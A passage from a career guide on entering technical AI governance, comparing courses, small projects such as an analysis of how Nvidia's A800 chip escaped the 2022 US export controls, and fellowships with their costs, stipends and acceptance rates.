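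| Government post | 1–4 years | Lower pay than industry; much work unrelated to AI | Who decides in practice, and what makes a proposal fail |
| Self-study | Weeks to a year | Little money, but unpaid time and few corrections | Nearly everything in the rows above |

Lost pay can cost a student more than tuition. Someone who leaves a job paying $85,447 a year, the bottom of NIST's range for the standards architect, to take a two-year master's loses about $171,000 before paying any fees. For the lower grade of that post, NIST accepts three years of doctoral study in place of one year of experience. The higher grade requires a further year of more advanced work, which study cannot replace. A doctorate makes more sense for people who want to do research, because it gives them time to produce publications like those NIST required of its research scientist.

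Industry jobs are the best source of technical depth in chips and security, because much of what engineers in these fields know is never published. For example, an engineer who has shipped a secure chip knows which of the protections described in textbooks the manufacturer dropped to meet a deadline. People who take these jobs intending to move into governance later risk never doing so. 80,000 Hours warns that the pay gap between leading AI companies and policy organisations widens with seniority, so moving means a larger pay cut each year.

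Working in government teaches people how decisions are made. Clarke thought that experience in or near an institution was very helpful for policy work, though not strictly necessary, partly because the real procedure differs from the official one. An insider sees things that an outsider reading the official procedure would miss, such as which office can quietly delay a rule. But most roles in the US executive branch involve a lot of work unrelated to AI risk, as *Techies Wanted* points out, and not everyone stays motivated.

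Self-study is a better start than its row in the table suggests. Several of the gaps that Clarke's interviewees saw in junior researchers were in factual knowledge, which anyone can gain by reading laws, case histories and technical papers. 80,000 Hours accepts self-study as a source of programming skill, and some employers set practical requirements that a person could partly meet at home. For example, the standards post in jobRxiv's *Assistant Research Scientist PREP0003709* required a degree and hands-on experience with at least two systems that use machine learning. But people who study alone have no one to tell them when their evaluation measures the wrong thing, so they benefit most when they publish their results and ask specialists for criticism.

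### Specialising early or staying a generalist

In a field this small, a newcomer can become one of the few people who understand a topic. Clarke's interviewees often valued researchers who knew a great deal about one or two important subjects with few other experts. According to 80,000 Hours, one substantial and widely read analysis can make someone without a long CV credible in Washington, and such an analysis is much easier to write after a year on one subject than after a year spread over six. Most of the twelve hypothetical people on Open Philanthropy's list had a clear specialism, such as chip engineering, biology or law.

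A topic can fall out of favour faster than a person can master it. In 2025, GovAI listed compute governance, the use of computing power as a means of controlling AI, among its areas of interest. In its 2026 advertisement, GovAI asks to what extent computing power is an important tool. This is a small change of wording at one organisation, but someone two years into a doctorate on computing thresholds might reasonably worry about it. The risk is lower in subjects with employers outside AI governance. A security engineer whose governance project loses support can get another security job, while an expert on one proposed treaty has fewer options.

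Generalists can argue that the hardest questions span several fields. Judging how far decentralised training undermines regulation, for example, requires some knowledge of networks, hardware prices, export law and the motives of the companies involved. For broad strategic research on how AI might develop, *Techies Wanted* describes the ability to think across disciplines as probably more important than formal training in them. Congressional staff also cover several areas of legislation at once, so an expert in a single subject might find much of the job frustrating.

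But none of the five employers behind the eight posts asks for breadth alone. GovAI wants broad familiarity with AI governance and established expertise in some domain. AVERI's *Expression of Interest*, a general invitation to senior candidates, uses "hybrid" for applicants with experience in both policy and engineering, which is a higher bar than a little knowledge of each. *Techies Wanted* itself warns that few people have the mix of skills for broad strategic research and that mentors for it are scarce, so planning to do such research is risky for a beginner.

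Differences in how long subjects take to learn also favour some specialisation. A chip engineer can probably get a working overview of AI governance in a few months of reading, whereas a policy generalist would need years to learn chip design. People with a technical background should therefore usually deepen it and read widely around it. Those without one have more reason to spend a few weeks on each of two or three areas before committing years to one.

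## Courses and small projects

People who want to try technical AI governance before leaving their jobs can take a course or do a small project. Either takes a few dozen hours. A course covers more topics in that time, but a project is closer to the actual work, so it is usually a better test of a person's fit.

### A governance course

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit, founded in 2022, that teaches AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Its free online course, *Frontier AI Governance*, takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks. Each of the six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour discussion led by someone who works in AI governance. A summary of BlueDot's programmes lists the course as 25 hours, but the units add up to between 36 and 42.

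BlueDot Impact's course opens with a unit on evaluating claims, in which participants look at METR, Epoch AI and system cards, the documents in which companies describe new models and the tests they ran. Later units cover who holds power over AI development, rival proposals for governing it, and the danger of a race between developers. The course has no technical entry requirement. It suits engineers who want to know which decisions their skills could inform, but not people whose job is to make a company comply with the law.

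BlueDot Impact rejects about 75% of applicants, but considers most of those it rejects good candidates for some other course. It looks for people who have already started to engage with the governance of advanced AI, can name a gap the course would fill, and have a plan for afterwards that is more specific than applying for fellowships. It has turned down people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word answers. When BlueDot Impact reviewed rejections from a 2024 governance course, four mistakes accounted for 92% of them, so a rejection reflects how the application was written more than the applicant's ability. The most common mistakes were a vague account of how the applicant would use the course (37%) and a misunderstanding of its subject (32%).

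Finishing the course shows that a person can read this material for 40 hours without losing interest and can defend a view of it in a group of seven to nine. A certificate adds little if people can earn it just by attending. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Fast-Track*, an earlier course, gave certificates to participants who attended all five discussions and did the required study. Its 2024 *AI Governance Course* also required a project, which at least gave employers something to read.

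The current course cannot show whether someone would be good at research, because its 40 hours of reading, exercises and discussion include no sustained piece of work. Its briefings and debates also would not show whether a person can build a monitoring tool or get an evaluation to run. Participants may learn more by asking their group leader for a frank opinion of their written exercises.

### A technical course and a professional certificate

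BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours and combines reading with small-group discussion. It covers current methods for making AI systems safe, gaps in the research, and where newcomers could contribute. The course is for machine-learning researchers, software engineers, and policy professionals who need technical grounding. Applicants should already understand the basics of how language models are trained.

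In technical governance, a safety course is most useful to future evaluators, who share many methods with safety researchers. Someone who finishes it should be able to follow an argument about whether a test of a model measures what it claims to. Finishing the course does not show that they can design such a test or write the code for it. The course is also a poor guide to whether someone would suit work on chips, cryptography or physical security. A specialist course or a conversation with an engineer would be a better guide to those fields.

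The best-known professional certificate in AI governance is probably the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), awarded by IAPP, a professional association that began in data privacy. According to IAPP's *Certification FAQs*, the exam lasts two and three-quarter hours and has 100 multiple-choice questions, of which 85 are scored. Candidates should plan on at least 30 hours of study. The passing score is 300 on a scale from 100 to 500, but IAPP warns that this does not mean answering 60% of the questions correctly.

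The exam has no formal prerequisites. *AIGP Certification*, a page by Training Camp, which sells exam preparation, lists the fee as $799, or $649 for IAPP members, and suggests that people who plan to stay in the field save money by joining. For someone who wants only the certificate, joining costs more. Over a two-year term, a non-member pays $1,049 ($799 plus a $250 maintenance fee), while a member pays $1,239 ($649 plus two years' membership at $295 a year).

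The AIGP covers AI legislation, including the EU's AI Act, and how organisations should develop, deploy and manage AI systems. Passing shows that someone knows the rules and vocabulary. Job knowledge tests like this are among the better predictors of performance in jobs that require the knowledge tested, which for the AIGP are mainly in corporate compliance. BlueDot refers applicants interested in compliance to the AIGP.

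IAPP publishes a list of everything that can appear in the exam, and every question has a predetermined correct answer. The exam therefore can't show whether a person can turn a vague question into one worth answering, a skill employers in technical governance say they want. It also doesn't require candidates to write, code or produce new evidence. An engineer who needs to learn regulatory terms might find the syllabus useful without taking the exam.

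### Why alumni in good jobs prove little

BlueDot's course page lists 25 organisations where its alumni work, including Anthropic, METR and the European Commission. The list would be accurate even if only one graduate worked at each, and 25 people would be about 0.5% of the 5,000 or more BlueDot has trained across all its courses.

BlueDot also claims that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, points out that BlueDot does not define an impactful role or give the number of graduates or its method. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes in the field. None had published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results.

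Even an accurate placement rate of 25% would not show how much difference the course made. Suppose, hypothetically, that 25 of 100 graduates get good jobs, and that 20 of 100 similar people do so without taking the course. The course then accounts for five jobs. If employers would otherwise have filled four of those five with someone equally good, the field has gained one person.

Many BlueDot graduates would plausibly have done well without its courses. BlueDot chooses people who are already active in the subject and have a good chance of reaching the institutions that govern advanced AI. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run its AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that because people enrol out of existing interest, "you'll never know the counterfactual" of the steps they took afterwards. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that staff looked up a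 few rejected applicants and concluded from what they were then doing that the course should probably have accepted them. This was only a spot check, but it shows that at least some people made good progress after being rejected.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. The two groups should be similar in ability, so a large difference in their later careers would probably come from the programme. Much of the information is public, because anyone can see on LinkedIn whether a person works at a safety organisation. Most programmes are too small to do this alone and would have to pool their data. BlueDot, which rejects about three applicants for every one it accepts, may be large enough.

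In the comments on the audit, someone who selects participants for ML4Good, another AI safety training programme, objects that a comparison of borderline applicants would miss the strongest participants. They expect the best three people in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replies that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to find a job without help. Both points are plausible, and no programme has published data that would settle the matter. Courses may also help people find work sooner or save employers time in screening, and a count of placements doesn't measure either. Until someone does the comparison, people have more reason to choose a course for what it teaches than for where its alumni work.

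### What makes a small project

A small project has one question, a deadline, a reader and a product. The question has to be narrow enough to answer by the deadline. "How should governments regulate chips?" is too broad, but "Would this rule have covered this chip?" is about right. The deadline stops the project from turning into open-ended reading and shows whether the person can decide when an answer is good enough. The reader should be a specific person who knows the subject. The product might be a two-page memo, a working script or a table of results, as long as someone else can inspect it.

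80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?* suggests reading a think tank report and writing a short summary and response. It also recommends looking for open problems in past mentors' projects at SPAR and Future Impact Group, which are part-time programmes. Writing a summary mostly tests whether someone can follow an argument. Technical people would learn more about their fit by trying to reproduce one number on which the report's recommendation depends.

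### Part-time projects with a supervisor

Hackathons are the shortest organised format. The Diplomatic Wire's *Governing AI in the Wild* lasts one day. Teams choose one of five topics, such as how to govern models that their developers no longer control, and write a policy brief. Judges from AI policy and safety choose three teams for cash prizes. The organisers publish the winning briefs and send a report on them to Canada's innovation department, the office of its AI minister and policy organisations in the EU. Participants get a deadline and real readers, which are hard to arrange alone. But one day is too short to show how someone usually works, and an outsider can't tell from a team's brief who contributed what.

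BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* is a 30-hour course in which participants contribute to technical research or engineering, with weekly mentoring from a specialist. Participants need coding experience, and BlueDot recommends taking its technical course first, which brings the total to 60 hours. The sprint is one of the better short tests for people considering evaluation work, because they try the work and get several rounds of expert criticism.

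SPAR and Future Impact Group are part-time, accept people from anywhere, and match them with mentors who supply the projects. AI Safety Camp has run since 2018 on $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Thomas-Walters audited programmes including SPAR and AI Safety Camp, and found that most last less than six months. Eight hours a week for three months comes to about 100 hours, more than three times the length of BlueDot's sprint.

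Data on the outcomes of these formats are scarce. AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 audited programmes that has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors cautioned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so participants who became much more involved afterwards might have done so without it.

According to BlueDot's retrospective on its March 2024 alignment course, doctoral students had the highest rate of high-quality projects, at only 27%. BlueDot suggests they did better because the projects were close to their normal work and their schedules were flexible. A mediocre first project is therefore the usual result, and it may reflect a busy month as much as poor fit.

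Unpaid work has sometimes led to a post. Bryce Robertson volunteered for Alignment Ecosystem Development, the organisation behind the resources on AISafety.com. The person in charge eventually handed the organisation over to him, and reports in a note to *Stop Applying And Get To Work* that Robertson has improved it far more than they would have. Robertson had helped for a while and shown that he did useful things without being asked, so his case is about sustained volunteering more than a single project. He also took over resources for newcomers, which is not technical governance work. Above all, people tell stories like this because they ended well, and nobody knows how many volunteers did equally good work and got nothing from it.

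### A worked project: the chip that escaped the rule

Working out why the US export controls of October 2022 did not cover Nvidia's A800 chip is a good small project because anyone can check the answer against public documents. Nvidia offered the A800 to Chinese customers after the controls, as an altered version of the A100, which developers used to train large AI models. The controls required exporters to get a licence to send the A100 to China, and the US government said it would normally refuse one, but the A800 needed no licence.

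The answer is in the conditions that the rule sets for a controlled chip. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip had to meet two conditions at once:

- It could exchange data with other chips, apart from ordinary memory, at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This total counted traffic in both directions over all connections.
- Its processing score was 4,800 or more.

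The score multiplies how many operations the chip can do by how many bits each operation handles:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 gives 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. The score is therefore

312 × 16 = 4,992

which is 4% over the limit. At 8 bits, the chip does 624 trillion operations a second, and the score is again 4,992.

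Next to the 312, the data sheet lists a second figure, 624, which applies when many of the numbers in a calculation are zero and the chip can skip them. The notes to the rule say to use the figure without skipping. Using 624 at 16 bits by mistake would double the score to 9,984. This wouldn't change the result for the A100, but it would for a weaker chip. A chip that does 200 trillion operations a second, or 400 trillion with skipping, should score 3,200, but the mistake would raise its score to 6,400.

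NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, carries 600 gigabytes a second on the A100, exactly the limit. The chip also has a slower standard connection that adds 64, for a total of 664. The A800 had the same processing speed, so its score was still 4,992, but its NVLink ran at 400 gigabytes a second, for a total of 464. It therefore met only one of the conditions, and the rule required both. If the rule had joined the conditions with "or", the A800 would have needed a licence from the start.

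Limiting the speed of links between chips makes some sense, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slower links can leave chips idle until those results arrive. But developers can partly make up for slow links by arranging the work differently. By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some chips outside its controls offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

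The Bureau of Industry and Security's revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. The National Law Review noted that it dropped link speed as a test. A score of 4,800 is now enough by itself, so the A800 is covered. The bureau also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area. A chip with a score of only 1,600 is now controlled at the strictest level if its density is 5.92 or more.

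The density test exists because buyers could otherwise get the same computing power from more, smaller chips. If a manufacturer cuts a design like the A100, with an assumed density of 6, into halves or quarters, each piece's score and area shrink in proportion, so its density stays at 6. The last two chips in the table are invented, and all four are meant for data centres.

| Chip | Score | NVLink speed (GB/s) | Controlled under the 2022 rule | Controlled under the 2023 rule |
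|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| Half of an A100 | 2,496 | 600 | No | Yes |
| Quarter of an A100 | 1,248 | 600 | No | No |

The quarter-size chip still falls outside the rule because its score is below 1,600. A buyer would need four times as many chips, with the extra connections, and an engineer would have to judge whether that is worth the trouble.

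The 2023 rule also has a lower tier, for chips with a density below 5.92. It covers those that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and those that score 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send these chips to China under an exception if they notified the bureau first. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if they score below 4,800, which keeps many gaming chips out of the rule.

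### What the exercise shows, and the memo

The mathematics is a single multiplication, so the project mostly tests care and curiosity. Participants have to read a legal text closely enough to notice that both conditions must hold, and look in the notes for which of two published figures to use. The project takes an afternoon, which is long enough for people to learn whether they enjoy this kind of checking. Those who do would probably enjoy a lot of the work on computing power.

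What people do after they have the answer is a better sign of fit. Someone suited to the work might ask what Nvidia would change next, or notice that the quarter-size chip gets through. They might also wonder whether the drafters overlooked the A800 or knowingly accepted chips with slower links. The public text doesn't settle that, and a careful writer would say so. The exercise doesn't test coding or laboratory skill, or whether a person can keep working on a problem for months.

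A supervisor could check that the person, not an AI model, did the thinking by asking them to classify an unfamiliar chip aloud. For example, a data-centre chip that does 160 trillion operations a second at 16 bits scores 2,560 (160 × 16). If its performance density is 4, the 2022 rule would not have covered it, but the 2023 rule puts it in the lower tier.

A two-page memo on the A800 would suit an official with ten minutes to read it and no engineering background. Written in late 2022, it could open with a recommendation to drop the link test, so that the processing score alone would trigger export controls. The rest of the first page would give the rule's two conditions, the calculation for the A100, and the one specification that Nvidia changed.

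The second page would compare the options. Lowering the link limit to 400 gigabytes a second would catch the A800, but Nvidia could respond with a chip just below the new limit. Dropping the link test would be harder to evade, because a manufacturer could then escape only by making the chip itself slower. It would also catch some chips that nobody uses to train large models, so the memo should propose an exemption and estimate what that exemption would let through. The memo would end with the main uncertainty, how much the slower links hamper training, and name a measurement that could change the recommendation.

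Such a memo could have gone to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which invited public comments on the 2022 rule until 12 December that year and asked whether a different scope of control was warranted for these chips. The bureau received only 43 relevant comments and replied to them topic by topic in the 2023 rule. Some commenters had pointed out that the processing score could be calculated in more than one way, and the bureau agreed and rewrote its technical notes. Most newcomers would not have this much effect, but a public consultation gives them a deadline and a reader who is obliged to look at what they send.

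### Doing projects instead of applying

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* takes the case for projects further. Its author began moving into AI safety in March 2025, spent about seven months mainly on applications for jobs and fellowships, and then gave them up to help existing projects. The advice is for people who expect advanced AI soon, have struggled to find a position, can motivate themselves, and have enough money to live on. The argument runs roughly as follows:

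1. So many people apply for entry-level places that beginners have almost no chance of getting one.
2. Applying teaches people to look competent, whereas doing the work makes them competent.
3. Advanced AI may arrive soon, so help given now is worth more than preparation.
4. Organisations have useful tasks that nobody is doing and will rarely refuse capable, free help.
5. People who do well as volunteers are more likely to be hired or funded than people who apply from scratch.

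The author concludes that such people should choose a risk they want to reduce and one to three promising ways to reduce it, find out who is working on those, and write to them with a specific offer.

The claim about competition is largely right, though the author gives no figures. A commenter reports that Future Impact Group was fairly open to beginners in 2023 and now accepts fewer than 2% of applicants. At that rate, an average applicant who made 20 independent applications would have only about a one-in-three chance of an offer. Some applicants have better odds, though, and the author does not discourage people from applying where they have good reason to expect success.

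Applying can also be a way to learn. Another commenter says that work tests made them a better writer, that some programmes sent useful feedback, and that the process clarified what different organisations do. They add that this depends on getting past the first round, so people who are repeatedly rejected on their application form alone gain none of these benefits. A person working alone may get no feedback either, so the post's advice to help an existing team is better.

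How much speed matters depends on when someone expects advanced AI to arrive. A person who expects it in 15 years has time for a doctorate or a few years in the chip industry, and could do more good that way. The argument for speed is meant only for people with short timelines, so this limits who it applies to without refuting it.

The most doubtful assumption for technical governance is that organisations will readily accept help. One reader who favours contacting mentors directly still expects few replies, especially to messages from strangers. Another points out that policy advocacy takes networks and credentials, and that people who don't know what they are doing can cause harm. The author answers that the work can be safe and take little effort, such as correcting mistakes on an organisation's website. This helps the organisation, but it tests almost none of the skills the job requires.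 Checking the figures in a draft report on export controls would carry little risk and reveal much more about those skills.

The author acknowledges that the link between volunteering and being hired is an assumption, but it is a reasonable one because employers spend a lot on recruitment and would rather hire someone whose work they have seen. A volunteer also gains a referee, which a person with a solo project lacks. But an organisation can value a volunteer and still have no salary to offer. Commenters disagree about whether money or experienced supervision is scarcer, and either shortage could leave good volunteers without a job. One supporter of the post has worked full time on AI risk for five years without a salary and has used up most of their savings.

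The most serious objection, raised by several readers, is that people with children, debts or no family support cannot work unpaid. One of them has also seen people pressed to leave jobs or degrees to prove their commitment. The author was living at the EA Hotel, which offers free or cheap food and lodging to people doing this sort of work. One commenter advises anyone who leaves a job to have savings for at least six months longer than they plan to need, and preferably a year.

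Most people can do a project without giving up their salary. A commenter estimates that many could find four to eight hours a week alongside a job, or 48 to 96 hours over 12 weeks. That is more than enough to write the chip memo, have an engineer criticise it and correct the mistakes, with time left to apply for the few posts where the memo would help.

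## Internships and fellowships

Someone who has done a small project and wants a longer trial can look for a policy internship, a research fellowship or a government placement. Most are full time, so they usually require leaving a job or interrupting a degree for at least two or three months. Organisations use these names loosely, so it is more useful to know who supervises the newcomer, what the newcomer produces, and what the host finds out about them.

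### How the three differ

| | Supervisor | Product | What the host learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy internship | A member of the host's staff, who assigns the tasks | Notes, summaries and parts of other people's reports | Whether the intern does everyday work reliably |
| Research fellowship | A mentor, sometimes from another organisation | A paper, memo or tool under the fellow's own name | Whether the fellow can choose a question and answer it |
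| Government placement | An official, or senior staff in a legislator's office | Briefings and draft text, often confidential | Whether a technical person is useful under official deadlines and procedures |

Different placements involve different work on the same proposal, such as one that exported AI chips should report their location. An intern at a think tank might collect figures for a colleague's report on it. A research fellow would write their own report, perhaps on whether a chip's owner could fake the signal. An engineer on a government placement might have one afternoon to tell a committee's staff whether a draft clause would work.

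The fellow finishes with a piece of work that any later employer can read, while the intern mostly has a reference. The engineer also mostly has a reference, because their memos stay in the office, but has seen how officials reach decisions.

### GovAI's fellowships

GovAI runs fellowships twice a year in London and Washington. In London, fellows join either a research track or an applied track. According to GovAI, applications to all three programmes for summer 2027 are open until 22 November 2026, and the fellowships start on 7 June, more than six months after the deadline.

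Fellows in GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* choose their own topic. They spend the first two weeks exploring the field and then settle on a proposal with a supervisor from GovAI or its network. That leaves about ten weeks to produce a report, journal article, op-ed or blog post. Fellows meet their supervisors weekly, and GovAI also runs seminars, sessions with outside experts and meetings where fellows criticise each other's drafts.

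Applicants to the research track first submit a written application. Those GovAI selects take an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, then a paid work test (a short sample of the job), then an interview. GovAI has no strict degree requirements. It looks for clear writing and reasoning, useful expertise, good judgement about which research is worth doing, and openness to feedback.

The applied track is the closest of the three to an internship, because GovAI or a partner organisation proposes the project. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* names the AI Security Institute among the partners for summer 2026. Past fellows have written memos for live policy decisions, designed a training programme for policymakers and built software to automate an organisation's work. GovAI intends this track for people heading for jobs where research is not the main duty, so the research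 track is a better fit for an engineer who wants to study chip verification.

The Washington programme also supports research, but it focuses on American politics and has an explicitly bipartisan membership. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* was open only to people who already had the right to work in the United States, whereas the London programmes can sponsor three-month visas. Promising undergraduates could apply, and people already working in Washington on relevant subjects could sometimes participate part-time. The listed selection stages were a written application, an abstract reasoning assessment, interviews and reference checks, and did not include a paid work test.

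### IAPS, MATS and Pivotal

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs the *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Fellows can work from Washington, London or home, but all must spend the first two weeks in Washington. Applications have closed.

It is less clear how much freedom IAPS fellows have. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship*, a notice for the summer 2026 round, offered an independent project with a mentor, but another advertisement for that round described fellows working one-to-one with an expert on the expert's own portfolio. The second arrangement is closer to an internship, so applicants may want to ask which one they would get.

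IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people at very different career stages, from undergraduates to a former senior official in the US Department of the Army. Ten are senior fellows. About a dozen have studied or worked in computing or engineering, but only a few mention chips or computing power among their interests. At least three had already done a fellowship at GovAI or MATS.

Two of MATS's seven tracks cover most of technical governance, which no longer has a track of its own. The *Policy and Governance* track includes research groups, called streams, on data-centre inspections and export controls, on verifying how actors use computing power, and on auditing. The *Systems Security* track has drawn people from chip design, cryptography and embedded systems, and some of its projects produce proposals for verification protocols. An engineer interested in verification could reasonably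 apply to both.

MATS mentors supervise more or less closely depending on the stream. The verification mentor offers about an hour a week, plus written comments on plans and drafts. In another stream, two mentors each meet the fellow for half an hour a week and expect a piece of work weekly. A mentor who supervises research on evaluating dangerous capabilities likes daily progress messages. MATS also employs research managers, who help fellows plan their projects and get past obstacles.

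For winter 2027, MATS asked applicants to write two answers of 200 to 600 words, provide two referees' contact details and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Some tracks had further questions. People who passed this stage applied to particular streams. Mentors then rank the applicants they want, often after an interview or work test, and MATS matches those rankings with the applicants' preferences. Only the empirical track, which covers experimental machine-learning research, adds standardised tests of coding and research judgement.

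Anyone who will be 18 when the programme starts can apply to MATS, whatever their nationality. MATS arranges US visas for its Berkeley office but says it gives no visa support for London.

Fellows at Pivotal, a London programme, spend nine weeks on a project with an outside mentor and meet a research manager every week. In Pivotal's experience, a strong match with one mentor can matter more than an applicant's general background.

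| Programme | Length | Stipend | Places | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London (winter 2027) | 12 weeks | £12,000 | Not announced | In person |
| GovAI, Washington (summer 2026) | 12 weeks | $21,000 | About 20 | In person |
| IAPS (spring 2027) | 12 weeks | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows | 28 in 2026 | Washington, London or remote |
| MATS (winter 2027) | 12 weeks | $19,200 | 120 across all tracks in summer 2026 | Berkeley or London, rarely remote |
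| Pivotal (summer 2026) | 9 weeks | £6,000 or £8,000 in an earlier round | About 25 | In person |

The stipends are not directly comparable, because MATS also provides housing and meals, while GovAI provides weekday lunches and help with travel. GovAI's Washington stipend is $1,750 a week, equivalent to about $91,000 a year, which is slightly more than the bottom of the salary range for the NIST standards architect described earlier. But it stops after 12 weeks, so someone who gives up a permanent job needs enough savings to live on while looking for another.

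Terms also change quickly. MATS's autumn 2026 programme lasted only ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month, while its winter programme pays $6,400 a month.

### Placements in government

TechCongress, a nonprofit programme in Washington, pays people with technical backgrounds to work for a member or committee of Congress, usually for about a year. The Horizon Fellowship makes similar placements in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Both programmes select their fellows, but an office also has to agree to host them.

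The host office sets a fellow's agenda, so an engineer who hoped to work on chip verification might spend a month on online fraud because the committee is debating it. A year is long enough for a fellow to see a proposal fail for reasons unrelated to its technical merits, which they would probably not see in three months of independent research. Some public-sector posts also require citizenship or a security clearance, so it is worth checking the requirements before preparing an application.

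GovAI's one-year Research Scholar position is something between a fellowship and a placement. Scholars choose their own projects, and some have spent part of the year on secondment to a government. At least one past scholar used the position to help define technical AI governance as a field. Applications are currently closed.

### How selective the programmes are

MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure counts everyone who submitted the first form. Among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. Acceptance rates are often published without stating which of these groups they cover, and a programme with a short form will look more selective because more people fill it in.

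The Pivotal fellowship reports that it typically admits around 3% of applicants. Many other fellowships admit fewer than 3%, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring. The review counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy, and gives a guess in the mid-hundreds for their total graduates each year. It projects 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 from AI safety research fellowships as a whole.

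Despite the low acceptance rates, at least a few governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for. According to the review, this may be because they struggled to find applicants who met their requirements. The review also suggests that they probably turn away many good candidates, since even the best selection methods are only moderately accurate and reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each.

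The only figures for technical governance alone come from the unbranded site discussed earlier, whose authorship is unconfirmed. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the following counts for the summer 2026 MATS round.

| Stage | All applicants | Chose technical governance |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 373 |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 341 |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 157 |
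| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 25 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 20 |

The admission rate for technical governance is probably not 5.4% (20 out of 373), because applicants could choose several tracks. The five tracks list 186 offers in total, but only 126 people received one, so many offers are counted more than once. Someone who chose both technical governance and empirical research, then got a place with an empirical mentor, would count among the 20. The number of places in technical governance could therefore be much smaller. MATS's own announcement of the cohort gives no breakdown by track.

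If the counts are right, the hardest stage for this group was review by mentors, who ranked only 25 of 157 people. Applicants would therefore benefit from spending most of their time on the questions for one or two streams where they have something specific to offer.

### The cost of applying

Suppose that someone has a 4% chance at each of eight fellowships, and that the results are independent. The chance of at least one offer is

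1 − 0.96^8 ≈ 28%

But one person's results at similar programmes are probably not independent. If a quarter of applicants have a 13% chance at every programme and the rest have 1%, the average is still 4%, but a random applicant's chance of getting at least one offer from eight applications falls to about 23%. It is 67% for the stronger group and 8% for everyone else. Applicants don't know which group they are in, but their results are evidence. After eight rejections, a person who started with average odds should estimate their chance at the ninth programme at about 2%.

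Applications can also take a lot of time. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag logged 22 hours on the MATS application, including 13 on questions from individual streams and three on a work test, and did not get a place. The application for the ERA fellowship took 3.5 hours and led to an offer, even though the applicant believed the admission rate was about 1%. Applying to seven programmes took about 60 hours in total and led to three offers.

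The 60 hours are for one successful applicant to mostly technical programmes, who is not a typical case. The opening forms took only about 21 of those hours, so someone rejected by every programme at that stage would have spent far less time. Later applications also take less time, because this applicant could reuse polished answers from the MATS form, and Astra, another fellowship, accepted the same references and coding score.

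Some programmes have made applying less of a burden. Pivotal shortened its main application form so that it takes most people less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. GovAI pays applicants to its London tracks for their work tests.

### Pivotal's calculator

In Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, the programme offers a way to decide whether an application is worth the time. It treats the application as a bet:

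expected value = P × (F + I − C) + L − A

P is the chance of acceptance. F is the stipend plus the value of covered expenses, and I is what the applicant would pay for the contacts, the mentoring and the good they might do. C is what the applicant would earn or achieve without the fellowship. L is the value of what they learn by applying, which Pivotal sets at £10, and A is the cost of the hours spent applying. Pivotal gives two fictional examples.

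| | Undergraduate | Early-career professional |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance (P) | 2% | 10% |
| Stipend and expenses (F) | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Intangible value (I) | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Income given up (C) | £3,000 | £16,000 |
| Cost of applying (A) | £80 for 4 hours | £180 for 3 hours |
| Expected value | £180 | −£20 |

The professional is five times as likely to get in but should not apply, because winning a place would leave them only £1,500 better off. They would need a chance of more than 11% for applying to be worthwhile, whereas the undergraduate needs only about 0.6%. If the professional completed the application in two hours instead of three, the expected value of applying would rise to £40.

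The result depends heavily on the intangible value, which Pivotal acknowledges is probably the largest part of the calculation and very hard to estimate. If the professional raised their estimate of it from £10,000 to £12,000, the expected value of applying would go from −£20 to £180. The calculator is therefore most useful for showing people how much they would have to value the fellowship for an application to make sense.

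Pivotal's advice on using the result also favours applying. It tells people to apply anyway if a negative answer feels wrong, and to trust the numbers if they get a positive answer but feel unsure. Pivotal does describe someone who should not apply, a person with a 1% chance, valuable time and a strong alternative job. Still, Pivotal has an interest in receiving more applications, and it pays $1,000 for recommending a successful applicant.

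A commenter who was applying for fellowships objected that the calculation assumes an applicant would otherwise have free time. Many people already submit as many applications as they have energy for, so each new one replaces another, perhaps to a programme where they had a better chance or would have received feedback. The commenter also expected that a few exceptional people would be likely to get in and most others would have almost no chance. Repeated rejection is also psychologically hard on applicants.

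Pivotal replied that applicants can include all this in the value they put on an hour, and that what they would do during the fellowship matters more because it lasts over a hundred times as long. This is correct, but to know what an hour is worth, a busy applicant has to estimate the value of the other applications, which is the problem the calculator was supposed to solve.

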